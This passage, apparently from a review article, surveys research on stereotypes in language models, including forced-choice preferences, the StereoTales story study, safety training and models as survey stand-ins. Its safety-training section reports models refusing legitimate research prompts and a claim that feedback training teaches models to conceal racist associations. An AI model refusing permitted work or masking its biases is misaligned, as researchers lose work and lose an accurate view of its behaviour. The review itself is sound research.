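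The link between wealth and competence fits the stereotype content model, which predicts that people see higher-status groups as more competent. Di and colleagues also call the trade-off between warmth and competence human-like, but they did not ask people to rate the regions. Warmth and competence rose together in the ratings by Ji and colleagues' Chinese students, but the two results do not conflict, because the students' list of groups included extremes such as drug addicts and soldiers. The difference shows why a language model's ratings need to be compared with human ratings of the same groups.

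The models also chose between pairs of candidates who differed only in where they came from. The nine tasks covered education, work and social life, and each pair appeared in both orders. In many cases one region won all its comparisons and another won none.

A forced choice cannot show how strong a preference is, so these results are not necessarily evidence of extreme prejudice. Suppose a model always picks the candidate from the richer region, however small the difference. The richest region wins all 33 of its pairings, the next wins 32, and so on down to zero. The resulting scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.30, the highest possible in this design. The models' standard deviations ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, so they came close to following a strict ranking of regions. This is a serious finding for anyone who uses a model to screen applicants, but the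 same figures would appear whether the model's preferences were weak or strong. Adding a "no preference" option, or giving one candidate slightly better qualifications, would help to show how strong the preferences are.

### Descriptions in a model's own words

In a 2024 study, Nicolas and Caliskan had ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 each list 50 characteristics of 87 groups, then coded the lists with the dictionaries they had used for people's free responses. The 14 dimensions of the taxonomy covered 93.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. An audit limited to those two dimensions would miss more than a third of each model's answers.

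The models mentioned each kind of content about as often as people did, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 across dimensions. They agreed less about direction, where the correlations were 0.56 to 0.60. The next table shows average direction for five of the eight dimensions that have one, from −1 (low) to 1 (high):

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
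| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Health | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Deviance | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

ChatGPT and Mixtral described groups as friendlier, more moral and more able than people did. But most of the disagreement over direction comes from one dimension, deviance. Leaving it out raises ChatGPT's correlation with people from 0.56 to about 0.92, so the low correlation does not indicate a general mismatch. The models may tend to call groups "unique" where people call them "normal", or the human and model studies may have coded the two ends of the deviance scale differently.

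These figures are averages over all 87 groups, so they show that models and people cover similar topics, but not that they describe each group the same way. Agreement about individual groups is weaker. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* reports a correlation of 0.50 between the direction of ChatGPT's answers about competence and the direction of people's answers.

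The same study separated direction from representativeness in models. ChatGPT described engineers and musicians as equally competent, but more of its words about engineers concerned competence. Across all groups, direction explained only about 5% to 6% of the variation in ChatGPT's representativeness scores. When tested with surnames, two language models showed no significant difference in the direction of competence between Hispanic and white Americans, but competence was less representative of the Hispanic names. A company that checked only whether its model called both groups competent would miss this difference.

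Representativeness also affected how the models evaluated groups overall. In ChatGPT, describing a group as more competent predicted a more favourable evaluation when competence was a prominent part of the description (coefficient 0.35), but not when it was a minor part (0.06). Nicolas and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people.

In the 2025 version of the taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan added ChatGPT 4.5 and asked the models separately for personal and cultural stereotypes. Both requests produced largely the same kinds of content. They also report that the lists predicted the content of stories the models wrote about the groups, which suggests that the results are not just an artifact of the listing task.

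### Stereotypes across 650,000 stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified one of 79 attributes for a character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The models produced over 650,000 stories. Three language models then inferred each character's other attributes, including age, religion, education and occupation.

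A single story about a Jewish banker proves little, since any given banker may be Jewish. The researchers therefore looked for combinations of traits that appeared disproportionately often. Suppose 2% of all characters are Jewish, but 7% of those with high incomes are. The ratio of the two, called lift, is 7 / 2 = 3.5. The researchers kept combinations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations.

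In a survey, 247 people in Britain rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 benign ones, such as children being students. All 23 models made non-binary characters work in the arts unusually often, and ten made high-income characters Jewish unusually often. Larger or more capable models did no better. Some of these models had nearly perfect scores on BBQ, where Claude Opus reached 99.7%.

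An association can have a high lift and still be uncommon. In the invented example, 93% of the rich characters are not Jewish. A high-lift association can also be true, since people with low incomes do have less education on average. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a real pattern can still do harm when models repeat it in story after story.

*StereoTales* has models write open-ended stories, but researchers code only the characters' demographic attributes, using a fixed list. The method can therefore show that models portray farmers as conservative, but not that they portray them as cold or incompetent. Applying the stereotype dictionaries to the same stories would help detect such traits, although dictionaries are less reliable on full sentences than on single words.

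The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half of them appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. Stories in English, for instance, tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. The British raters may have been less able to recognise harmful stereotypes from other cultures, so the counts for some languages could be too low.

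Di and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching from Chinese to English left the regional rankings mostly unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.75. The two findings are compatible because a rating prompt names the region and the trait in either language, whereas a story prompt leaves the setting open, and its language suggests where the character lives.

### The effect of safety training

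Companies train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, often by having people compare responses and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This could make a model's stated stereotypes more favourable without removing the associations behind them.

Nicolas and Caliskan's results fit this idea. Answers from the two chatbots with safeguards were positive on average (0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral, on a scale from −1 to 1). Answers from the basic version of Llama 3, which had no chatbot training, were neutral (−0.03), as people's are. However, the three models came from different companies and learned from different text, so comparing one model before and after safety training would be better evidence.

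Hofmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had this training, all the top adjectives for African Americans were positive and all those for the dialect were negative. But RoBERTa, which was trained without human feedback, showed a similar split. Its top adjectives were "passionate", "musical", "radical", "loud" and "artistic" for African Americans, and "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy" for the dialect. Human feedback may widen the gap, but it cannot be the only cause. Writers may also choose their words more carefully when they name a racial group, and a model trained on their text would learn the difference.

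Training also affects which questions models will answer. When Ostrow and Lopez gave models the same three tasks as their human participants, the models generally refused to use negative terms, so the researchers had to remove those terms from the list. Gemini refused about a third of all prompts until they turned off its safety settings. People's average ratings of the seven gender and sexuality groups ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, while the models' ranged from 3 to 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still placed the groups in much the same order as people did, with nonbinary people rated least favourably. When the models wrote freely, their descriptions of nonbinary and bisexual people were more negative and focused on hardship.

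The order in which a model ranks groups is more informative than how favourably it rates them. A model that gives every group at least 3 out of 5 may still rate some groups clearly higher than others.

The pattern resembles people's habit of leaving out unflattering content, and Bai and colleagues draw a parallel with people who hold egalitarian beliefs but still show subtle bias. The parallel is useful for designing tests but explains little, because a person may stay silent out of embarrassment or conviction, while a chatbot's refusals depend on what its developers rewarded. Those refusals can change with the next version or, as with Gemini, with a setting.

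Despite current safety training, every model in *StereoTales* produced associations that it rated as harmful. The models' harm ratings roughly matched people's (a correlation of 0.62), but the models tended to underrate harm related to age, religion, immigration, education and income, and to overrate harm related to gender, which has long been a focus of safety work. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

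### Can models stand in for respondents?

If a model's answers matched people's closely enough, researchers could study stereotypes without recruiting participants. Agreement on well-known groups is weak evidence that models can replace participants, because models have probably learned from the psychological literature. A model that rates elderly people as warm but incompetent might be reproducing what people believe, or the findings Fiske and colleagues published in 2002.

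Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no established meaning. They asked 300 Americans what objects, concepts and feelings the images brought to mind. Other participants predicted how members of two opposing groups would answer, such as Republicans and Democrats, or morning people and night people. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks. For the first task, the researchers told the model which group it belonged to.

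To measure how different the two groups' answers were, the researchers had a language model guess which group each set of words came from. A result of 50% is no better than chance. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses when GPT-4o mini did the guessing:

| Groups compared | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3 | 65.0 | 90.4 |
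| Men and women | 53.8 | 74.8 | 84.9 |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0 | 77.1 | 99.9 |
| City and country people | 50.8 | 74.9 | 95.4 |
| Morning and night people | 51.9 | 78.2 | 97.0 |

Republicans and Democrats saw similar things in the images. People expected the two groups to differ somewhat, while the model predicted a stark difference. The model's predictions also varied far less than people's. Their content resembled neither what members of the groups had said nor the answers the model had given when assigned to a group. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", to distinguish it from the milder exaggeration they found in people.

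GPT-4o mini may be especially good at recognising its own stereotypes. When Llama did the guessing instead, the figure for the model's political predictions fell to 83.8%, but people's also fell, to 57.4%, so the contrast remains. A more serious problem is that the guesser never learned from real answers and could recognise only differences it already associated with the groups. A result near 50% therefore does not prove that the groups saw the images identically. The instructions also told people, falsely, that research had found differences between the groups, which probably made their predictions more stereotyped.

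The researchers also tested whether more information about individuals would help. They gave GPT-4o mini a participant's answers to three images and asked it to predict the answer to a fourth. The predictions were still too uniform, although they correctly showed little difference between groups. This test covered people's own interpretations, so it is evidence that the model underestimates how much individuals vary. It does not show whether the model would still exaggerate group stereotypes if given the extra information. Both models were small and already old when the study appeared in July 2026, and newer ones might do better.

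The lack of variety matters for any measure that depends on differences between people, such as the distinctiveness score. Asking one model the same question 80 times, as Zhao and colleagues did for each image, gives a precise estimate of that model's answers but does not capture 80 people's views. A model's average answer may be close to the average person's without showing how many people share it.

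Language models are more useful earlier in the research, when their lists and stories could suggest attributes missing from a questionnaire, including some that respondents would hesitate to write down. Researchers would then have to ask people about those attributes, since only people's answers can establish whether anyone holds the stereotype.
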